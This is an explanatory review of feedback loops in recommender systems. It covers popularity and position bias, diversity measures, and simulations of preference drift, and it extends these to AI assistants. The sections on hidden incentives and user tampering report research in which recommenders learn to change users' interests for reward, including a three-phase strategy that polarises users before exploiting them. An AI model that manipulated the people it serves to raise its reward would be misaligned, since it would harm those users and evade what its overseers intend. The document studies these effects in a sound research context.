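# Feedback loops in recommender systems: model quality, share of attention, and what they mean for AI assistants

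## How a recommender changes the data it learns from

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items for a person, usually by predicting what that person will click, watch or buy. Such systems order posts on Facebook and X, videos on YouTube and TikTok, films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Their predictions are based on records of people's past behavior, much of which was a response to earlier recommendations. In this feedback loop, recommendations influence people's choices, and those choices become data for the next recommendations.

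Critics say the loop narrows what people consume, makes popular items more popular, shifts opinions and changes what creators produce. Researchers disagree about which of these effects are real and what causes them. The same questions now apply to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which hundreds of millions of people use. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, counts these assistants as recommenders because they too offer something in response to a request.

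### From logged clicks to the next ranking

The loop starts with a log of behaviour. YouTube lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys among its main signals, and says its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. Engineers use the log to train a predictor, a model that estimates, for instance, the probability that a given person will watch a given video. *Scoring*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, describes how a first pass gathers candidates (popular items, things friends liked, things similar to past choices) and a more complex model then scores and sorts them. The platform shows the top of the list, people respond, and their responses enter the log for the next round of training.

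The score usually measures engagement, meaning immediate actions such as clicking, liking or continuing to watch. A platform may care more about revenue or about keeping users for years, but it has no good way to tell how showing one particular post affects either, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. It can see at once whether someone clicked. The ranking code that X published in 2026 also relies on engagement. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code ranks posts by predicted engagement, and most hand-written rules have been removed.

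A log of clicks is an unreliable record of taste, partly because people can click only on what they see. Only recommended items receive feedback (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, 2025), so the log holds little about other items. People also click more on items higher on the screen. A simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximated observed click rates by giving the item in position n a weight of n to the power −0.8, so second place counts for 57% as much as first, and tenth place for 16%. People may also click on things they don't like. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest.

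Chaney and colleagues call the resulting problem algorithmic confounding. A person's tastes shaped the earlier recommendations, and both influenced the click, so the click alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The problem affects testing as well as training. Engineers commonly test a new model by hiding part of the log and checking how well the model predicts it. If an older recommender shaped that log, the test favours models that resemble that recommender, and some of their measured accuracy comes from the resemblance.

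### Two equal songs

Suppose a music site offers two songs, A and B, which listeners like equally. By chance, A has 12 clicks and B has 10. In each round, the site puts the song with more past clicks on top, and 100 listeners visit. Sixty click the top song and 40 click the lower one, a difference due only to position.

| After round | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Gap | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
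| Start | 12 | 10 | 2 | 54.5% |
| 1 | 72 | 50 | 22 | 59.0% |
| 2 | 132 | 90 | 42 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 192 | 130 | 62 | 59.6% |
| 10 | 612 | 410 | 202 | 59.9% |

After ten rounds, A's lead has grown from two clicks to 202, and anyone who took the log at face value would conclude that listeners prefer A by three to two. The gap in clicks grows without limit, but A's share levels off at 60%, the share that the top position earns. If the recommender showed only the leader, A would have 1,012 clicks and B would still have 10. A's share therefore depends heavily on how steeply attention falls from the top of the list to the bottom.

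Real clicks involve luck, so B might overtake A early on. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, proved that in a broad class of such systems the order eventually stops changing, with probability 1. In one of their examples, each item has a propensity to attract clicks, plus a bonus for its current rank. An item's chance of getting the next click is its propensity plus its bonus, divided by the sum of all items' propensities and bonuses. If each song has a propensity of 2 and the top position has a bonus of 1, the top song's chance is 3/5 and the other's is 2/5, matching the 60 and 40 in the table. Either song can end up on top permanently, depending on early luck.

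Now let B be the better song, with a propensity of 2.5. While A is on top, it still gets 3/5.5 of the clicks, about 55%, so the worse song can keep its lead indefinitely. B is certain to overtake only if its advantage is at least as large as the bonus.

The same thing can happen outside entertainment. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of predictive policing in which software sent officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers found more crime where they were, their reports went back into the software, and the simulated distribution of crime drifted from the historical one.

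Feedback loops can help users, because past clicks carry information. Germano and Sobbrio (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, modelled a search engine and found that ranking by popularity helps people learn the truth if their clicks lean towards it strongly enough. Popularity ranking can also send disproportionate traffic to a handful of wrong sites because there are so few of them. Some loops correct themselves. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* compares them to a thermostat: a reader who gets too much sport loses interest and clicks on something else, so the system shows less sport.

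### Terms that researchers use differently

Popularity bias is the tendency to give already popular items more exposure than people's tastes alone would give them. Some songs are better or appeal to more people, and would lead the charts without any recommender. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) calls this the natural bias in the data and distinguishes it from what a recommender adds. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers measure at least three separate things as popularity bias: how popular the recommended items are, how unevenly recommendations spread over the catalogue, and how far one person's recommendations depart from the popularity of what that person chose before. A listener who plays only hits and is recommended only hits would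 show strong bias on the first measure and none on the third.

The Gini coefficient puts a number on unevenness. It runs from 0, when consumption spreads evenly over the items, towards 1, when all of it falls on one item. With n items in ascending order of plays, x₁ to xₙ, the formula is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ).

Take four listeners, each of whom plays a different favourite song ten times. Every song has 10 plays, and the Gini coefficient is 0. A recommender then suggests song 1 to everyone, and the three listeners with other favourites give it half their plays. The totals in ascending order are 5, 5, 5 and 25, and the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numerator is −15 − 5 + 5 + 75 = 60, the denominator is 4 × 40 = 160, and the coefficient is 0.375. (With four items it can't exceed 0.75, the value when one song takes every play. Only a long catalogue can come close to 1.)

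Three of the four listeners now hear more variety than before, while total listening has become more concentrated. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) discusses this combination as the "diversity paradox". A report that "diversity fell" therefore means little unless it specifies whether diversity fell in each person's listening or in the total.

The listeners have also become more alike. This is homogenisation, in which different people's choices, writing or ideas converge. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, separate diversity between users (how much their average choices differ) from diversity within users (how varied each user's choices are). They define the filter bubble effect as diversity between users divided by diversity within them, so it is strong when users differ greatly from one another and each chooses from a narrow range. By that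 definition, the recommender in the four-song example weakened the filter bubble effect, partly by making the listeners more alike.

"Filter bubble", which the activist Eli Pariser coined in 2011, usually refers to an algorithm that narrows what one person sees. "Echo chamber", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2001, usually refers to like-minded people who seek each other out and hear their own views repeated. Either could exist without the other, since a personalised news feed could put someone who talks to nobody in a filter bubble, and a mailing list with no algorithm could be an echo chamber. But usage varies widely. *Communicative Feedback Loops* quotes the media scholar Axel Bruns, who defines both by people's choices, echo chambers by whom they connect with and filter bubbles by whom they communicate with. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit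 Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) found so many incompatible definitions and measures that they advise empirical researchers to drop these terms and track three variables instead: what the system shows, what people engage with, and what people think.

A preference shift is a change in what people think or want, rather than in what they click. Songs A and B involved no preference shift, because every listener liked both equally throughout. A content shift is a change in what creators, publishers or writers produce in response to a system. For example, TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and videos under 15 seconds still dominated after it lifted its length limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that the signal may be the reason, since viewers finish short videos more often.

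### Four candidate causes

One candidate is model quality, meaning how accurately a system predicts people's responses and, where a study specifies it, how far ahead it plans. A better model, one that separated the effect of position from the appeal of the song, would have found songs A and B equally appealing and could have alternated them in the top position. But accuracy might do harm in other cases. Pedreschi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly eroded users' interests, while some randomness in their choices slowed the process.

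The ranking objective is the quantity a system is built to maximise, such as clicks, watch time or approval. Two equally accurate models with different objectives can fill a feed with different things. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) treats these objectives as the key to how feeds behave. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely viewers were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread until it switched to ranking by expected watch time.

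People also have tendencies that would exist under any ranking. They look at the top of a list first, copy what is popular and often prefer what they already agree with. Stray and colleagues note that an algorithm's design determines only the link in the loop from what people engage with to what they see next. Psychology and the rest of society determine how what people see affects what they think, and how that affects what they engage with. It is hard to divide the blame between people and the algorithm, because a weak tendency can have a large effect once a ranking learns from it.

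That leaves mediated share, the fraction of a population's choices or attention that passes through one system. If half of the 100 listeners ignored the list and split evenly between the songs, A's lead would grow by 10 clicks a round instead of 20. The effect need not grow steadily with mediated share. Pedreschi and colleagues mention a traffic simulation in which navigation apps could lengthen journeys once the proportion of drivers using them passed a threshold.

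Most studies vary one of these four causes and hold the others fixed, so a large effect from one is not evidence that the others are weak.

### What "more distortion" can mean

The claim that a bigger or better recommender distorts more can mean that each person changes more, that more people change, or that people change in the same direction. Suppose a ranking leads every user to play two songs in each hundred that they would otherwise have skipped. If the site grows from one million users to ten million and the effect on each user stays the same, we can tell by arithmetic, without a study, that ten times as many people change.

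Two questions are in dispute. The first is whether growth or better prediction also increases the effect per exposure, which is how much one recommendation or ranking changes what the person who sees it does or thinks. In the song example, that would mean going from two extra songs per user to five. The second is whether the changes all favour the same songs. If the two extra songs differ from user to user, ten million small changes may leave the charts roughly as they were, but if everyone gets the same two, those songs become hits. A well-personalised system might have a large effect on each person but move people in different directions, while a crude bestseller list might have a small effect that moves everyone in the same direction. Better prediction could therefore make distortion worse by changing each person's choices more, and milder by making those changes less alike.

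In a simulation, a researcher can change one cause and rerun the same world. Researchers often vary the adoption rate, which is the probability that a simulated person picks from the recommended list rather than choosing on their own. The results depend on the behaviour the researcher programmed. For example, Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed, so their simulation could show people's behaviour becoming more alike but not their tastes changing.

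Experiments that randomly assign individuals to different feeds give the best evidence on how much a feed changes real people. But Pappalardo and colleagues point out that the control group is still affected by the choices of people in the treatment group, which can bias the comparison. These experiments also can't show what creators would do if the whole platform switched feeds.

Observational studies cover whole platforms, including creators, but they can't easily show whether people watched something because the system showed it or because they wanted it anyway. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that researchers need records over time of what the system showed, how people responded and how the platform retrained the system on those responses. The datasets available to researchers typically contain only users' choices.

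## Simulated users: do better recommenders shift preferences faster?

Listeners' tastes stayed fixed in the two-song example, but in some simulations they change. Each time the recommender shows an item, the simulated person's interest in it goes up or down, and researchers compare how far different recommenders shift the same person's tastes.

Much of the argument that model quality is to blame for preference shifts rests on two of these simulations. In one, a system with perfect knowledge of the user's interests shifts them faster than systems that must learn from clicks. In the other, a system that plans ahead shifts them further than one that doesn't.

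### A user who changes with every click

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models one user and a set of items. The user's interest in item a at step t is a number, μₜ(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. At each step the recommender shows some items and the user clicks on some of them. The recommender then updates its estimates, and the user's interests also change. Items are independent, so a click on one football video doesn't affect the user's interest in another.

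The paper calls a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Distance here means the square root of the summed squared changes over all items, written ‖μₜ − μ₀‖. There are two versions of the definition:

- Weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ with probability 1. The distance eventually passes any number we care to name, though it may shrink again in between.
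- Strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ with probability 1. The distance passes any number and eventually stays beyond it.

Two theorems give conditions under which this happens to an item that the recommender keeps showing forever. Weak degeneracy requires a threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling, plus a technical continuity condition. These conditions are so easy to meet that even an interest that rose or fell on a coin toss, with no reinforcement, would satisfy them.

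The theorem on strong degeneracy requires stronger assumptions. Interest can change by at most a fixed amount at each step, and once it is far enough from zero in either direction, it must be expected to move further away. Under these conditions, interest goes to plus or minus infinity. The theorem therefore assumes self-reinforcement and derives its consequences.

In the simulation, a user whose interest in an item is μ clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises interest by the item's step size, δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. For an item with interest 1 and a step size of 0.01, the click probability is 0.73, so the expected change per showing is 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about 0.0046. The expected change is 0.0076 at interest 2, 0 at interest 0, and −0.0046 at interest −1. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to strengthen, and they do so faster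 as interest moves further from 0.

### Five recommenders, one user

Jiang and colleagues gave the user 100 items, with starting interests drawn at random between −1 and 1 and step sizes between −0.01 and 0.01. The recommender showed five items per step for 5,000 steps. Averaged over 30 runs, the five methods they compared finished in this order:

| Drift | Recommender | How it picks five items |
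|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Takes the items with the largest step sizes, whatever the user's current interest in them |
| Second | Oracle | Has the user's exact current interests and takes the five highest |
| Third | Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item, from a range that narrows as evidence builds up, and takes the five highest draws |
| Fourth | UCB (upper confidence bound) | Adds a bonus to each item's average click rate, larger for items it has rarely shown, and takes the five highest totals |
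| Slowest | Random | Draws five items at random |

All but the random recommender soon narrowed to about five items.

Accuracy doesn't obviously speed up drift, because the items a user likes most today may not be the ones whose appeal is growing fastest. Jiang and colleagues assume that, given enough time, the self-reinforcing items fill the top of the user's interests, ranked by how fast their appeal grows. They call this the surfacing assumption. If this holds, a recommender that shows the user's current favourites also shows the fastest-growing items, so perfect accuracy produces the fastest drift.

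In the simulation, the plain Oracle didn't meet this condition. It kept recommending the items that happened to start at the top and never showed faster-growing items further down. Adding random noise to its rankings sped up drift by letting some of those items through, but larger amounts of noise slowed it down. So even in this model, a slightly inaccurate system can cause more drift than a perfect one.

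Exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is still uncertain, slows drift because it uses slots that would otherwise reinforce a favourite. A larger pool of items gives Thompson sampling and UCB more to explore. In longer runs of 20,000 steps, with pools of 10 to 10,000 items, bigger pools slowed drift under those two methods and the random one. They sped up drift under both Oracles, which don't explore and had more extreme items to choose from.

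Continually adding items to the pool can stop drift altogether. An item shown a limited number of times can change a user's interest only by a limited amount, but in a fixed pool at least one item must keep reappearing indefinitely. In runs of 10,000 steps, drift stopped under Thompson sampling when the pool grew in proportion to time. Slower growth was enough for the random recommender and UCB, although UCB's curve still rose slightly. Drift continued under both Oracles at every growth rate tested.

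### Drift depends on how often an item appears

Once the user clicks on an item nearly every time, the change in interest is roughly the step size multiplied by the number of showings. The random recommender shows each of the 100 items about once in 20 steps, while the Oracle can show a favourite at every step. For the item with interest 1 and step size 0.01, following the average change from one showing to the next gives these results after 5,000 steps:

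| Recommender | Showings | Final interest | Final click probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, if the item stays among its top five | 5,000 | about 50 | almost 100% |
| Random | 250 | about 2.7 | 94% |

At any given level of interest, each exposure has the same effect in both rows. The Oracle shifts the user's preferences faster only because a few items make up a much larger share of what it shows.

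The Oracle's drift also looks less dramatic in the last column, where a nearly twentyfold gap in interest corresponds to a gap of six percentage points in clicks. Interest can grow without limit in this model, but at interest 5 the user already clicks 99% of the time. Nearly all of the Oracle's drift happens beyond that point, where it barely changes what the user does.

Jiang and colleagues never vary mediated share, which is different from an item's share of the recommendations, because their user gets everything from one recommender. But their formula suggests how mediated share would affect drift. Suppose the user gave the Oracle only a twentieth of their attention, and nothing they saw elsewhere affected their interest in the item it recommends most. The Oracle would then show them that item about as often as a random feed that had all of their attention, and their interest in it would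 drift at about the same speed. In this model, the effects of accuracy and mediated share on drift speed multiply.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

A short-sighted, or "myopic", recommender picks whatever is expected to get the best response now, while a long-horizon recommender picks items to maximise the total response over many steps. Engineers usually build long-horizon recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward. Switching from a myopic recommender to a long-horizon one gives the system more foresight but also changes what it maximises, so the planning horizon is partly a matter of model quality and partly a matter of the ranking objective.

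In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of recommender on the same simulated users. They represented each user's preference as an angle on a circle and started every user near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the user saw a selection of items and usually chose one close to their current preference. Their preference then shifted according to a rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. They lean towards preferences they expect future content to satisfy, but they also hold on to what they like now.

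The researchers made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, near 80 and 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so it could benefit from moving users into one of those regions.

To judge the results, the researchers needed some idea of how preferences would have changed anyway. Ideally, they would have compared against a person who could see and take in all the available content. They approximated this with a user who receives random recommendations, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They then scored each recommender on the user's engagement at the time, how well the chosen items would have suited the user's initial preferences, and how well those items would have suited the preferences the user would have developed naturally.

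| Recommender | Engagement | Fit to initial preferences | Fit to natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender gathered users into one small region of the circle. The short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The recommender in the bottom row also planned ahead, but its objective included the two fit scores along with engagement.

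Carroll and colleagues report that the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. These percentages compare the sums in the last column, so the first doesn't mean that preferences moved 35% further. They are also hard to interpret, because parts of the sum can be negative and zero has no special meaning. The penalised recommender had an advantage because it was trained on the quantities that make up the sum.

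The separate columns are more informative, and show that planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but that by the end the chosen items had no net value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty reversed this loss of value but reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%. The systems with and without the penalty both planned ahead, so the difference between them came from the objective.

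The researchers also tested whether a platform could detect such shifts without access to users' real preferences. They trained a model on simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how preferences would move under a new recommender. For one unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the model estimated a sum of 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. This error made the recommender look better than it was, but the model still ranked it well below the penalised one.

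It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real platforms. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that this would not happen in every real setting. The simulation shows that planning can do harm when some preferences are more profitable than others and users' preferences are easy to change.

### Why a system might gain by changing its users

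Krueger, Maharaj and Leike made the general argument about incentives earlier, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their example, engineers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. It might change people's interests or who stays on the platform. If moderate users leave, a system that predicts extreme users well will look more accurate. In the paper, "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data.

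Such an incentive can exist without affecting what the system learns. Short-sighted training normally hides it, because the benefits of changing users arrive later and training never connects them to the earlier action. Krueger and colleagues showed that an engineer can expose the incentive by accident. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between "defect", which earns half a point more now, and "cooperate", which earns a whole point more on the next turn. A program trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and under ordinary training it nearly always did.

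The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs often began to cooperate. A copy that had cooperated on the previous turn received the benefit at the time of the comparison, so selection favoured it, even though each copy still learned only from its immediate reward.

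By the same logic, a company might train recommenders to optimize only for short-term results but keep whichever version does best in month-long tests. It would then be selecting for long-run effects on users, even if no one intended this.

In a toy news recommender, population-based training produced more accurate predictions and faster, larger changes in users' interests. When Krueger and colleagues compared systems at equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. This is some of the most direct support for the view that quality matters, since the incentive to change users' interests led to extra shift only with the stronger predictors. The simulation favoured this result, though, because showing an article always raised interest in its topic, and the researchers stress that some shift would occur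 under any recommender "by construction".

They also tried to remedy this by rotating the programs through different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the news recommender. The same concern applies to any system trained on human feedback, including language models that learn from users' approval.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a more deliberate-looking strategy. They define user tampering through a causal chain in which a recommendation changes a person's opinions, the changed opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks count as reward. Tampering is learnable if the system can get more reward through that chain. To tell whether a particular system exploits this effect, one has to compare its recommendations with those the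 same training process would produce if recommendations couldn't change opinions. If they differ, the system is exploiting the effect.

The simulated system gave each user 30 recommendations, each for an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Each time the user saw a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rose, up to 75%. The system used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

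The learned strategy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user's type. If the user was left-wing, the second quarter consisted mostly of right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. The system then switched to left-wing articles, which the user had come to like more. Right-wing users got mostly left-wing articles and then right-wing ones. Centrists, whom the system couldn't polarise, got centrist articles. The pattern also appeared with types of user that weren't included in training.

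Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong-left user if nothing changed. If the system instead used ten of those recommendations for right-wing articles, they would get one click, and the remaining 20 would need more than 11 for the strategy to increase total clicks. The ten right-wing articles would therefore have to raise the user's click rate from 40% to more than 55%. A short-sighted system would never use this strategy, because each right-wing article replaces a 40% chance of a click with a 10% chance. A long-horizon system would use it only if each exposure had a large enough effect.

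In the simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans's system earned only slightly more reward than a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. The small difference also means a company would have lost little by using the simpler system.

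### Different assumptions about people

All these results depend on a rule for how people change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two ways to get one, borrowing it from existing models of opinion change or learning it from data, and the choice between them can reverse the conclusion.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assumed that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Preferences and items are both arrows of length 1, and a person's liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. After the recommender shows item q to a person with preference p, the new preference is

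p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where p·q is the liking and η sets how impressionable the person is. Suppose an item lies 60 degrees from someone's preference, so that their liking for it is 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the recommender shows nothing else, the angle falls to 34 degrees after ten showings and 14 degrees after 20, and liking rises to 0.83 and then 0.97.

A recommender can therefore succeed here without being good. It can pick any item the person mildly likes and keep showing it until they love it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total loss from doing this, compared with a perfect match at every step, stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs.

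The better recommender also shifts the person's preferences less, because the person stops moving once they match the item. Someone who starts 60 degrees from the recommended item moves 60 degrees, while a more accurate system that found an item 10 degrees away would move them only 10. In Jiang and colleagues' model, by contrast, interest could grow without limit, and the Oracle increased it the most.

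Accuracy doesn't remove the problem entirely. If a service has fewer items than users, and each user keeps getting the item nearest their preferences, users near the same item end up with the same preferences. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse, and show that mixing recommendations can avoid it. Suppose a person's preference lies midway between two items, 30 degrees from each. If the system shows only one, the person's preference moves to that item. If it picks between the two at random, showing each half the time, the pulls cancel and the preference stays roughly in place.

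The proof assumes that people become less impressionable over time and that there are enough suitable items. It also requires the system to have or infer the person's initial preferences. A more capable recommender would strike this balance better, so the objective determines whether its capability shifts preferences or protects them.

Choosing content at random does not by itself prevent preferences from shifting. In earlier work cited by Dean and Morgenstern, Hązła and colleagues used the same rule but showed everyone the same randomly chosen content. The population still split into two opposed camps, without any personalisation or prediction. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that random recommendations led to drift, only more slowly. The natural shifts in Carroll and colleagues' simulation were those that occurred under random recommendations.

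In a model closer to a real recommender, the result depends more on the user. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) criticised Jiang and colleagues for treating items as unrelated and for having no systematic account of how items get recommended. Their own model uses matrix factorisation, a standard technique that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts liking from how well the lists match, so a click on one item changes the predictions for similar ones.

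Kalimeris and colleagues assumed that people are always a little more enthusiastic than the system predicts about items with positive scores, and a little less so about items with negative scores. For a user of medium sensitivity (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), when the system predicts a 73% chance of a click, the true chance is about 85%. The gap almost vanishes when opinions are firm, so when the prediction is 88.1%, the true chance is 88.6%. Each time the system raises its estimate, the user's enthusiasm rises above it again, so the estimate never settles. They proved that the estimate stops changing only when the system predicts no preference at all, and that any deviation from that point grows.

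In their simulations, the range of items users saw narrowed faster when the system concentrated more heavily on its top-scoring items. More sensitive users also drifted faster under the same system, and the researchers concluded that the size of the effect is "ultimately up to the user". Like the other models, this one assumes the reinforcement, because it defines the user as staying ahead of the prediction.

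The opposite assumption, that people get bored with repetition, is at least as familiar from ordinary life. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and note that boredom would create negative feedback, which their model leaves out. Jiang and colleagues show in an appendix how much this would matter. If each showing changes interest by kμ + b, where μ is current interest, then interest explodes when k is positive but settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, for example, each showing closes a tenth of the gap between current interest and 1, so interest levels off at 1 however many times the item is shown.

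The main simulation by Jiang and colleagues contains some self-correcting items. About half of its step sizes are negative. For an item with a negative step size, a click lowers interest and a showing without a click raises it, so interest tends back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but their theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't apply to the self-correcting items.

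People may also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some of them to protect their existing preferences. The paper cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically, and the psychological idea of hedonic adaptation, in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If opinions do return to a baseline, a person who cuts down on recommended content would drift back towards their earlier preferences, and mediated share would determine how much of the shift lasted.

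None of the simulations in this section varies mediated share, as simulations with many users can by changing the adoption rate.

### Evidence from live systems

Large platforms use reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta, but wrote in 2022 that how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". More recent papers on live systems mostly measure viewing, saving and return visits.

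*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews one of the best-known cases, a reinforcement-learning system that recommended videos on a live service. One correction to its training nearly tripled how often it nominated videos that had not historically ranked at the top. Another raised watch time by 0.85%. The work assumed that today's recommendation affects what a user will want tomorrow, but according to the survey, the study didn't isolate this effect or show that the gains came from it. The clearest documented change was a wider choice of candidates, the opposite of what happened in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

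"Long-term" objectives in industry can also be modest. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest, where users save images and come back to them later. It predicts which items a person is likely to save and revisit, and ranks them higher in the hope that the person will return to the site. A system like this favours items associated with return visits, but it doesn't have to predict how a sequence of recommendations would change someone's tastes. According to the paper, many existing methods still put immediate engagement first.

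An algorithm designed to maximise long-term reward may not achieve it either. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) tested several methods in settings where repetitive content drove users away. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods earned reasonable rewards in each round, but their users left early, so their total rewards were low. A method that doesn't learn to avoid boring users is unlikely to learn a three-phase strategy for polarising them.

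An experiment at Facebook suggests that a recommender can show people more of one kind of content than is good for engagement, its own measure of success. Kalimeris and colleagues selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week contained borderline nudity. For half of these users, the researchers multiplied such videos' ranking scores by 0.1. Over three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group, the treated users saw less of this content and interacted with videos up to 2% more. The experiment didn't test whether anyone's preferences had changed.

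The most detailed evidence on how a live recommender responds to its own data comes from one of China's largest short-video platforms. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a week-long campaign from 2022 in which celebrities told late-night viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen group of users until each had received one. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed only a tiny part of the feed.

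Late-night use rose by 15% during the campaign and total use by 2%. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Their feeds also had more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books and cars, long after the boost had ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been underestimating some users' appetite for celebrity entertainment. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data on whether they liked it. The campaign made it show them more, people responded, and the next updates recommended more related videos. On this account, the feedback loop improved the match between users and videos without anyone's tastes having to change. Usage went up because the recommendations got better, which supports a link between quality and consumption but not one between quality and preference shift.

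A change in tastes could produce similar results. In almost every category, treated users watched a larger fraction of the videos they were shown. This could be because the system had learned what they already liked, or because they had come to like short videos more. The experiment recorded what the platform showed and what people watched, but it didn't include a survey of what they wanted.

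## A simulated shop and music service: varying how often people follow recommendations

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* varies mediated share by changing the adoption rate, or how often people follow recommendations, in simulations built on real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. The researchers simulated the same two years with five adoption rates and eight algorithms, so their results are relevant to both reliance and model quality. On Amazon, demand generally became more concentrated as people relied more on recommendations, but the size of the effect depended on the algorithm, and the most accurate algorithms didn't concentrate demand the most. On Last.fm, total demand changed much less.

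### Two products and one recommendation

Economists were using an adoption rate well before this. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) analyzes its effect in a shop with two products. Each customer has a probability p of choosing product A unaided. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The probability that the next customer buys A is therefore p(1 − r) + r while A leads and p(1 − r) while B leads.

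If customers would choose A 70% of the time unaided, the formulas give these long-run results:

| Adoption rate r | A's chance while leading | A's chance while trailing | Where A's market share settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 56% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 35% | 85% in about 73% of runs, 35% in the rest |
| 0.8 | 94% | 14% | 94% in about 57% of runs, 14% in the rest |

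B can keep a lead only if A's chance of being chosen while it trails is below one half, which here requires an adoption rate above about 0.29. At lower rates, recommendations just enlarge the favourite's lead. At higher rates, early luck can decide which one wins permanently, as with songs A and B, and luck matters more as adoption rises.

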